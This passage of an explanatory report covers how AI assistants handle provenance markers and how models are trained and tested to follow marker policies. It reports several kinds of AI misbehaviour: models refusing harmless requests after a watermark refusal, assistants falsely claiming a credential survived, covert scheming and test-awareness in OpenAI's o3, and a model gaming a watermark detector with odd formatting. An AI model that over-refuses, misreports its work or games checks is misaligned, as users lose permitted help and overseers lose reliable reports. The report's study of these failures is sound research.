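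In *MixDetect*, one of these later projects, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a single score can hide how many words AI changed and how heavily. Their score multiplies the share of words changed by the degree of change, on a scale from 0 to 1, so light changes to 80% of the words (0.8 × 0.25) and heavy changes to 25% of them (0.25 × 0.8) both give 0.2. Their detector therefore estimates the two quantities separately for every word. Given one edited and one unedited word, it ranked the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. The overall score rose when AI edited a text further, fell when people edited AI text, and hardly moved when people edited human text.

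AI editing also changes a text's style in different ways from AI writing, not just to a lesser degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and AI-generated ones. The generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than the human ones and higher entropy, meaning that word use was spread more evenly. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied but lowered entropy. A detector trained on fully generated text may therefore rely on the wrong signs when it checks an edited essay.

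These tools could help a teacher decide which essays to discuss with students, but they misclassify one text in ten, so they are a poor basis for punishing anyone.

### How readers interpret AI labels

Readers often draw the stronger conclusions anyway. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A "false" label had three times the effect, so participants weren't treating the two labels as the same.

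The second experiment tested why. According to The Decoder, some participants read that "AI-generated" meant AI had only improved clarity and style, while others read that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Only participants who were given the second definition or no definition were sceptical. Without a definition, people seem to assume that AI did everything. Bylines may leave more room for interpretation. In research reported by PsyPost, most readers of articles described as written "with" or "by" AI imagined some kind of collaboration between people and software.

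Labels on pictures can affect how people judge the words beside them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people. The posts combined true and false claims with real and AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI picture labelled, and one saw some labels on the wrong pictures.

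Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups with labels were also more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI pictures and to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The differences were small, but they show that even accurate labels can mislead. A reader might doubt a true report of a flood because its picture came from Gemini, or trust a false one because it came with an old photograph.

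A platform that wants to warn people about a false post needs a label about the falsehood. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes earlier research in which labels about how content was made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels about the content's potential to mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing it.

### Proofreading, translation, rewriting and pasting

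**Human text proofread by AI.** If Claude corrects 12 words in a reporter's 600-word article, it should keep her byline and any signed record of her draft. An "AI-generated" badge would mislead readers because of how they understand the phrase. If the file can hold a record, the most accurate update is an entry saying that AI corrected the grammar, though the law doesn't require a mark for such edits.

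When an AI assistant translates human text, it should update the marker. If Claude translates an English text into Spanish, its new watermark correctly shows that a model chose the Spanish words, but the original byline should stay too, with a line such as "Translated from English by Claude". A reader who doubts a quotation in the Spanish version needs to know that the original is in English and that a machine translated it.

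When a person rewrites AI text, whether the old mark should stay depends on how much they changed. After light changes, the mark is still accurate and should stay. Anthropic suggests that once someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. But if Claude invented a statistic and the writer only reworded the sentence around it, the false statistic remains after the mark is gone. A label such as "Drafted with Claude, rewritten and checked by the author" would be more accurate than the old mark or no mark. Usually only the writer can add this label, because a program that later receives the finished text can't determine how it was produced.

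When someone pastes a marked passage into an unmarked document, the marker should stay with that passage and not spread to the rest. If 150 of an article's 600 words came from Claude, calling the whole article AI-generated is wrong about three-quarters of it, and removing the marker hides the origin of the other quarter. Thai and colleagues distinguish this kind of text, which has a clear boundary between authors, from a paraphrase, which mixes the person's ideas and the model's words in every sentence. The clear boundary makes it easy for the author to identify the passage accurately, either by putting it in quotation marks or by naming its source beneath it.

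### When a kept marker gives new material a false origin

An assistant that follows an instruction to keep bylines can mislead readers too. Suppose the newspaper editor asks Claude to expand the reporter's article about the flood, and Claude adds three paragraphs, including one that blames the mayor. If the reporter's name stays at the top with no note about the additions, readers will think she made the accusation. Unlike a Content Credential, a byline has no hash check to show that the text has changed. The assistant should either keep the name and add a note saying what it wrote, or ask the editor how to credit the new paragraphs.

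AI companies can be falsely blamed in the same way. If someone deletes the word "not" from a 400-word answer by Claude, the meaning may reverse while the detection score in the earlier example drops only from 10 to about 9.9. The detector would correctly detect Claude's involvement, and a reader might wrongly blame Claude for the reversed sentence. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content, take excerpts from it or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it.

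A forger can put a mark on text that the company's model never touched. Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* reports an experiment in which researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, tried to forge earlier watermarks. A detector expected to flag 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts flagged at least 74% of their good paraphrases of unmarked text. This shows that a very low false positive rate on ordinary writing offers little protection against deliberate imitation. The researchers didn't test Claude's watermark, which may be easier or harder to forge.

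A false AI label can also discredit genuine material. Altay and Gilardi's participants doubted human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated as much as real AI headlines. One of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' pre-survey focus groups worried that wrongly labelled historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

### Whether an itemised record would settle the dispute

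A record of what the human and the AI each contributed would settle many arguments about a marker's accuracy. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests that readers don't mind AI help when they know it was limited to style. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes that showing the human contribution beside the AI one can stop readers from assuming that AI worked alone.

However, the wording has to be specific. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) includes a sample disclosure that an AI tool added "an extra layer to the editing process", which could mean anything from fixing commas to rewriting the article. A longer version lists the tool's help with structure, language and fact-checking, and adds that a journalist approved the result. Few people will read all that on every article, so a short label that opens into a fuller record seems the best compromise.

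A list of the edits is also better than a grade. A grade of 20% could describe light proofreading throughout or one invented section, which should worry readers much more. The assistant's software can make the list by comparing the text before and after the edit, whereas EditLens and MixDetect have to estimate the changes from the finished text alone.

Editing software can record only the changes it makes itself. Suppose a student pastes in an essay that ChatGPT wrote and asks Claude to fix the punctuation. The record could truthfully state that Claude changed 2% of the words, and a teacher might conclude that the student wrote the other 98%. To prevent this, the record would have to list the source of the original text as unknown unless the text came with its own provenance record, which most pasted text lacks.

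Readers and writers also disagree about when AI use needs to be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), participants judged hypothetical situations as either readers or writers, and readers were more likely to consider disclosure necessary. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers considered disclosure more necessary, while writers considered it less necessary. A writer who accepts an assistant's suggestions without much thought may therefore see no need to record the AI's involvement when readers most want to know about it.

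## How a model can be trained and tested to follow a policy

Software can copy a credential into a new file, but the model decides whether to keep a byline or take a logo off a picture. A company with a policy on provenance markers must therefore get its model to follow it. No published study appears to have trained a language model on any of the four views as a complete policy, but researchers have measured how existing models treat copyright notices and visible marks, and have trained models to do some of what these policies require.

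### How existing models treat notices and marks

*Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models with 43,200 simulated queries. These asked the models to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate passages from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation, some with copyright notices. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, tested 12 models that can read images with similar requests about pictures of text. The table gives the share of requests that some of these models refused.

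| Model and year of study | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 53% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 22% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 (2025) | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The 2025 figures are for text without a copyright notice. Adding a detailed notice as text raised GPT-4o's average refusal rate from 62% to 73% and Claude 3.7's from 7% to 28%, but Gemini 2.0 still refused only 4% of requests. When the notice was inside the image, GPT-4o's rate stayed at 62% and Claude's rose only to 20%.

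GPT-4o's pattern of responses would suit none of the four views. The model would usually have refused to translate the flood article for the newspaper editor, even if her paper had licensed it, and would usually have helped someone disguise a copied article by paraphrasing it. Both teams counted refusal as the better response to all four tasks, whoever was asking. They also measured how closely the output resembled the original, not whether the author's name or the notice was still attached. Their results are therefore of little use for judging preservation, and newer models have replaced all those in the table.

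A different problem is that a model may refuse harmless requests after refusing to remove a watermark. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked it to remove the white text so that he could see the picture. ChatGPT refused, and also refused to make a clean recreation of the room. He then asked for four unrelated images, including a coffee cup and an abstract pattern. Over 30 such conversations, ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless requests. In ten control conversations, it refused none of 40.

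The control conversations had no uploaded picture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the removal request from that of the upload. It also covers only one product on one day. Still, it shows that a refusal can make a user lose much more than the edit they asked for. Starting a new conversation was the only remedy DeVilling observed.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-editing models respond to the picture as well as the request. It paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions, so any difference in a model's response to the two groups had to come from the pictures. The paper didn't test watermarks, but the same design would suit them.

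Google's and OpenAI's editors refused 87% and 82% of the harmful instructions, and whether the picture was safe made almost no difference. Google's editor carried out 13.1% of these instructions on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones. OpenAI's editor refused one harmful instruction every time but carried out another a third of the time, although a moderation tool had scored them the same. Yang and colleagues suspect that the editor was reacting to particular words, such as "inappropriate". If editors respond to requests about marks in the same way, they may refuse any request containing the word "watermark", regardless of whose mark it is.

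### Turning each view into a rule

Training needs a rule specific enough that two people would agree on whether a response follows it. "Respect provenance" is too vague. For each view, the table lists a rule for the model and a separate task for the software around it.

| View | Rule for the model | Job for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every readable marker | Keep names, notices and badges, and change only what the user asked to change | Carry signed records into the new file |
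| Let the user decide | Remove the user's own markers on request, and mention any personal details in the file | Tell the model what the file's record contains |
| Refuse only when the aim is to hide origin | Help unless the request as a whole points to deception or infringement | Tell the model who signed the file |
| Mark the new output | Never promise unmarked output | Add a watermark and, where possible, a credential |

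The last rule needs the least training because the software carries out nearly all of it, while the third needs the most because the model has to judge the user's purpose.

A model may need only a reminder at the right moment to follow some rules. In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues built a tool called CopyGuard that reads any text in an image, looks for a copyright notice, and searches the web for the source if it finds none. When the user's request looks like copying, it warns the model. CopyGuard raised Claude 3.7's average refusal rate on content without notices from 7% to 64%, and in a separate check it caused no refusals of requests to summarise or comment on a text.

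CopyGuard enforces the wrong rule for an editing assistant, since it discourages translation. But a similar tool could flag an article's byline to the model, with a reminder to keep the name. Models that don't follow such reminders may still need training. In the 2024 study, Xu and colleagues found that repeating a copyright warning ten times reduced how much protected text GPT-4 Turbo copied, but didn't stop the copying.

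### From a written rule to example answers

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) can easily make a model refuse too often. The 2025 study found that models fine-tuned for copyright awareness often rejected any material they were given, even for legitimate tasks. A model trained only on examples of bad removal requests may learn to refuse any request that mentions a mark.

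Training on pairs of requests that ask for the same edit for different purposes can prevent this. Under the third view, for example, the model would learn to help a photographer who wants her name removed from a picture's record because she is in danger, and to decline when someone else wants her name removed so they can enter the picture in a competition as their own. It would also learn to make an essay less stiff for a newsletter, but to decline the same edit for a freelancer who says his client bans AI text and mustn't find out.

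Some pairs of requests should have the same purpose but different wording, such as "remove the watermark" and "tidy up the bottom corner" for the same unlicensed agency photo. Others should contain alarming words but have an innocent purpose, such as a request to remove the water marks from a picture of a table, where the user wants to get rid of stains.

A company that changed its policy to one of the other views could reuse most of its paired requests but would have to replace many of the answers. Under the second view, for instance, the assistant would help the freelancer too.

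OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that would suit these rules. It teaches a model the text of a written policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. Applied to provenance markers, the first stage would work like this:

1. Developers attach the written rule to each request and tell the model to consult it.
2. The model reasons about the rule and writes an answer.
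3. A second model, which also has the rule, discards answers that break it.
4. Developers train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but with the rule removed from the request.

The model then learns to apply the rule without being shown it. This also gives developers some reasoning to inspect when the model makes a mistake. If it refused to crop the flood picture, they could check whether it had misread the rule or mistaken the byline for an agency's overlay.

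### Partial answers

OpenAI later changed the method to teach models more options than fully helping or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out the harmful detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. OpenAI used this training for GPT-5.

In a second stage of training, the model responds to requests and receives a reward for each response. Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help.

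One of two otherwise matched models was trained with this method and the other with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

Partial answers suit requests that combine an acceptable edit with an unacceptable one. If a user asks an assistant to brighten the sky in an unlicensed agency photo and remove the overlay, it can brighten the sky, leave the overlay and suggest buying a licence. That is more useful than refusing everything, and the agency loses nothing.

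Safe completion helps less when removing the marker is the whole request. It works by judging the harm in the answer, and detailed instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever receives them. A picture without a logo isn't harmful in itself, and can be a legitimate brochure or a stolen photograph depending on who owns it. The freelancer's request also has no obvious halfway version, because a partial rewrite would only be lower quality.

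OpenAI adopted safe completions partly because its older model o3 gave opposite answers to two requests for the same dangerous information when one sounded more suspicious. The purpose test deliberately allows different answers to requests for the same edit, so it keeps some of that weakness, and users can learn which wording works. Training can reduce this by teaching the model to rely on the type of marker as well as the user's words.

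### A reward that software can partly check

A reward for ordinary edits could combine the quality of the edit with the metadata it keeps. One simple version is:

R = q(0.5 + 0.5m) − 0.5n − f

Here q is the quality of the edit, from 0 to 1, and m is the share of the file's metadata records that survived, counting only those the system could have kept. n is 1 if the model refused needlessly, and f is 1 if it made a false statement about what happened to a marker; each is otherwise 0. The weights are invented, and a company would have to tune them.

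| Response to a request for a square crop | q | m | n | f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good crop, record kept | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Good crop, record lost, user told | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Good crop, record lost, "your credential is intact" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Original file returned unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

The reward multiplies quality by retention because, if it added them, a model could earn points for returning every file untouched, which keeps all the metadata.

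Software can calculate m by validating the finished file. It should give credit only if the record matches the new picture and lists the original as its parent. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by copying the old manifest. Software can also check many of the model's statements about markers against the file. A person or another model has to judge the quality of the edit, and developers have to label in advance which requests deserve help.

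Requests that the policy forbids need a different reward. The model could lose 1 point for carrying out the removal and earn up to 1 for a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something useful. It would still lose 1 point for a false statement.

Rewarding retained metadata makes sense only when the model affects whether the metadata is kept, such as when an agent chooses an image tool and writes the new record. If the company's software always copies the credential, or always drops it, every response gets the same metadata reward m, and the model learns nothing from it.

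An assistant might also falsely say it kept a credential, either because it never checked or because it knows the user wants to hear that. The penalty for false statements is meant to address this. Giving the assistant the validator's result would prevent the first kind of false claim, and training may reduce the second. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training on a written rule against covert behaviour cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in tests. Rare but serious failures remained, and models may have behaved better partly because they were more aware of being tested.

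### Training a model to write its own marker

Normally the software that picks each word adds a text watermark without the model's involvement. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, from August 2026, trained models to write the watermark themselves when the prompt instructs them to. This would let people add a watermark without access to the software that runs the model. The machine-learning conference ICML used a similar idea in 2026 to catch reviewers who had AI write their reviews, and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

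The researchers used three kinds of instruction. The first listed tokens to favour. The second listed half the letters of the alphabet and asked for more words beginning with them. The third gave a secret string of letters and asked for successive sentences whose first letters spelled it out. A detector with the same list or string then calculated how unlikely the result would be by chance.

None of the fourteen existing models tested produced a detectable watermark from the token list in more than 12% of answers, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked answers. Gemini 3 Pro followed the letter instruction so strongly that the watermark was detectable in every answer, but its writing got worse. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the letter and sentence instructions without a similar loss of quality.

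The researchers then trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They couldn't simply collect good examples from the models, because the models rarely produced any. Instead, they used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher received a question without the watermark instruction. Software raised the scores of suitable tokens as it wrote, so its answer carried the watermark anyway.
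2. The student received the question and the instruction, but no help from the software.
3. Training adjusted the student until its probabilities for each next token resembled the teacher's. Some examples had no watermark, so that the student would also keep its normal way of writing.
4. In a second stage, the student wrote several answers to each question. The detector scored them, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

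For the token and letter instructions, the software added 3 to the score of each favoured token, which raised its probability relative to the other tokens about 20-fold (e³ ≈ 20). The student learned to reproduce this preference when given the instruction. Copying the teacher's probabilities gave the student more information than copying its finished answers, because a watermark is spread across many slight preferences in word choice.

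The table shows how often the detector found Qwen3-14B's watermark, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Instruction | Before training | After training | After training and one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour listed tokens | 2.0% | 94.1% | About 45% |
| Favour words with listed first letters | 3.6% | 99.6% | About 63% |
| Spell a string with sentence openings | 24.5% | 98.5% | About 61% |

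The average rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 33.7% to 96.8%. For Qwen3-14B, the results also held up with new keys, a reworded instruction, and questions about medicine and finance. A judge model's ratings of its answers hardly changed.

The paraphrase results look better when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC was still between 0.87 and 0.90 after one paraphrase, and between 0.80 and 0.87 after three. But a fact-checker has to use a threshold, and at the 1% setting one paraphrase hid the watermark in roughly 40% to 55% of answers. A program trained to defeat watermarks got more than 97% of answers past the detector, but those answers lost much of their content. Among rewrites that kept nearly all the content, the program did no better than an ordinary paraphrase.

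Both training stages were useful. When Qwen3-14B was trained with only the detector's reward, its detection rate on the letter instruction fell from 3.6% to 0.8%. Its rate on the sentence instruction reached 99.4%, but the model cheated by using odd formatting and split words to put the right letters where the detector checked. A reward for keeping metadata could produce similar tricks, so developers would have to read some of the outputs as well as the scores.

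The study shows that a model can write a marker itself. This could help a small business that builds on another company's model and can't change how that model picks words. The business could put its own letter list in the prompt and keep its own detector. The token list would be less practical because it contains about 17,700 tokens. Anyone who discovered either list could put the same mark on other text.

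The study doesn't show that a model can preserve someone else's marker. The model had the key in its prompt, whereas an assistant translating an article that ChatGPT drafted doesn't have OpenAI's key. The model was also answering open-ended questions in English, which allow far more choice of words than proofreading does. The study also didn't train the model to judge requests, so a model that followed every watermark instruction perfectly could still remove a photographer's name for someone stealing the photo.

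### Training an image editor to keep someone else's watermark

The closest published work on preserving an existing watermark is on images. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits images from written instructions, to preserve watermarks. Before training, between 16% and 75% of watermarks were still detectable after its edits, depending on the watermark and the kind of image. After training, 98% to 100% were detectable at a nominal 1% false positive rate.

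The training minimised this quantity:

loss = a × D + b × max(0, τ − A)

D is the difference between the new edit and the one the original model would have made. A measures how accurately a decoder reads the watermark after the edit, and τ is the target accuracy, which Wu and colleagues set to 1. The weights a and b balance the two aims. Training affected only the last 6 of the model's 28 editing steps, which determine fine detail after the layout is fixed. The edited images looked almost the same as ordinary edits, although some lost a little texture in brush strokes and rain.

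Two tests showed that the high detection rate came from the editor preserving existing watermarks, not stamping the same one on every picture. When the researchers edited unmarked pictures, the decoder found a watermark in no more than 1.1% of them. They also edited pictures whose watermarks carried random messages the editor had never seen. For the two watermarks that allowed this test, the decoder recovered 92% to 99% of each message's bits.

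When the editor was left unchanged and the decoder was retrained to read damaged watermarks, the decoder still found only 15% to 23% of them on bedroom pictures, which suggests that the edit had destroyed the information. For edits like these, the editor has to preserve the watermark while it makes the edit.

An assistant could use such an editor without knowing the watermark's message or having its decoder. But the company needs the decoder to train the editor, and a yes-or-no detector like the one Google offers for SynthID images wouldn't be enough. The results also come from a separate editor trained for each watermark and type of picture, so they don't show that one editor can preserve every agency's mark.

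A model can also preserve a watermark that it should remove. The trained editor kept the watermark even when the instruction replaced the whole scene. If someone turned the flood picture into a picture of a fire, the agency's watermark might survive and lead readers to a record about a flood. A company using this method would need a rule for when an edit changes a picture so much that the old watermark should be removed.

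### A test set and four measures

Testers would need files and texts whose markers and owners they already know. They should pair each item with an ordinary edit request and three requests to remove the marker, one with an acceptable reason, one with a deceptive reason, and one with no reason. Requesting the same ordinary edit on an unmarked copy of each item would show whether the marker itself causes refusals, and whether the assistant claims to have kept a marker that was never there.

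*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), which proposes a stress test for image watermarks, similarly separates accidental damage during ordinary editing from deliberate removal. A single "survival rate" would mix careless software with a model's willingness to help a deceiver. Four measures keep these problems apart:

| Measure | Calculation | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Markers still present and valid after ordinary edits, as a share of those the system could have kept | High |
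| Wrongful refusal | Legitimate requests refused, as a share of all legitimate requests | Low |
| Compliance with deceptive removal | Deceptive requests carried out, as a share of all deceptive requests | Low |
| Honest reporting | Responses that correctly say what was kept, lost or impossible to check, as a share of all responses about a marked item | High |

Companies should publish all four scores, because a model can do perfectly on one by failing another. For example, a model that refuses every request never complies with a deceptive one, but it also refuses the legitimate ones. Companies should also report retention separately for bylines, credentials and watermarks, since a good average could hide the loss of every credential.

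The test for wrongful refusal should continue after the first request. DeVilling's coffee cup would be a good follow-up, because testers who stopped at the watermark request would have missed most of the harm. The test for honest reporting should count a claim that a rewrite has removed a text watermark as false unless the assistant had a detector to check it with.

Some requests, such as "make this sound human" with no other context, shouldn't count towards either refusal measure, because reasonable people disagree about whether a model should help with them under every policy. Testers can report how often the model helps with these requests without counting either helping or refusing as a mistake. They should also test the model on wordings, file types and marks kept out of the training data, so that it can't pass by memorising examples.

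The test needs many more legitimate requests than deceptive ones, because a good assistant rarely refuses a legitimate request. If the true wrongful refusal rate is 2%, a test with 250 legitimate requests has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. With 5,000 requests, the margin falls to about 0.4 points.

In the two copyright studies, GPT-4 agreed with people on whether a response was a refusal in 98% and 99% of sampled cases. That is good enough to compare GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0, but an error rate of 1% or 2% could be as large as the wrongful refusal rate. People should therefore check every response the grader marks as a refusal, and a sample of the rest.

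### How many refusals would be mistaken

A model can do well on these measures even if most of its refusals are wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests to edit marked content are deceptive, and an assistant refuses 95% of the deceptive requests and 2% of the others. It would refuse 950 deceptive requests and 1,980 that are not deceptive.

It refuses 950 of the 1,000 deceptive requests and 1,980 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, so 68% of its 2,930 refusals are mistaken.

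| Share of requests that are deceptive | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 16% |

Catching more deceivers would hardly change this. If the assistant refused all 1,000 deceptive requests, 66% of its refusals would still be mistaken. Reducing wrongful refusals from 2% to 0.2% would lower that share to 17%.

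Whether 68% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a mistaken refusal takes a minute to sort out and a successful deception costs a photographer her fee, a company might accept two mistaken refusals for every deception it stops. But if each mistaken refusal also blocked the user's next four image requests, as nearly always happened in DeVilling's sessions, 1,980 mistaken refusals would lead to almost 10,000 refused requests in total.

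The result also depends on the type of request, so a company should do this calculation separately for each type. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 people asking to remove a stock agency's watermark had no right to the clean picture. The same assistant would correctly refuse about 903 of them and mistakenly refuse only one of the other 50.
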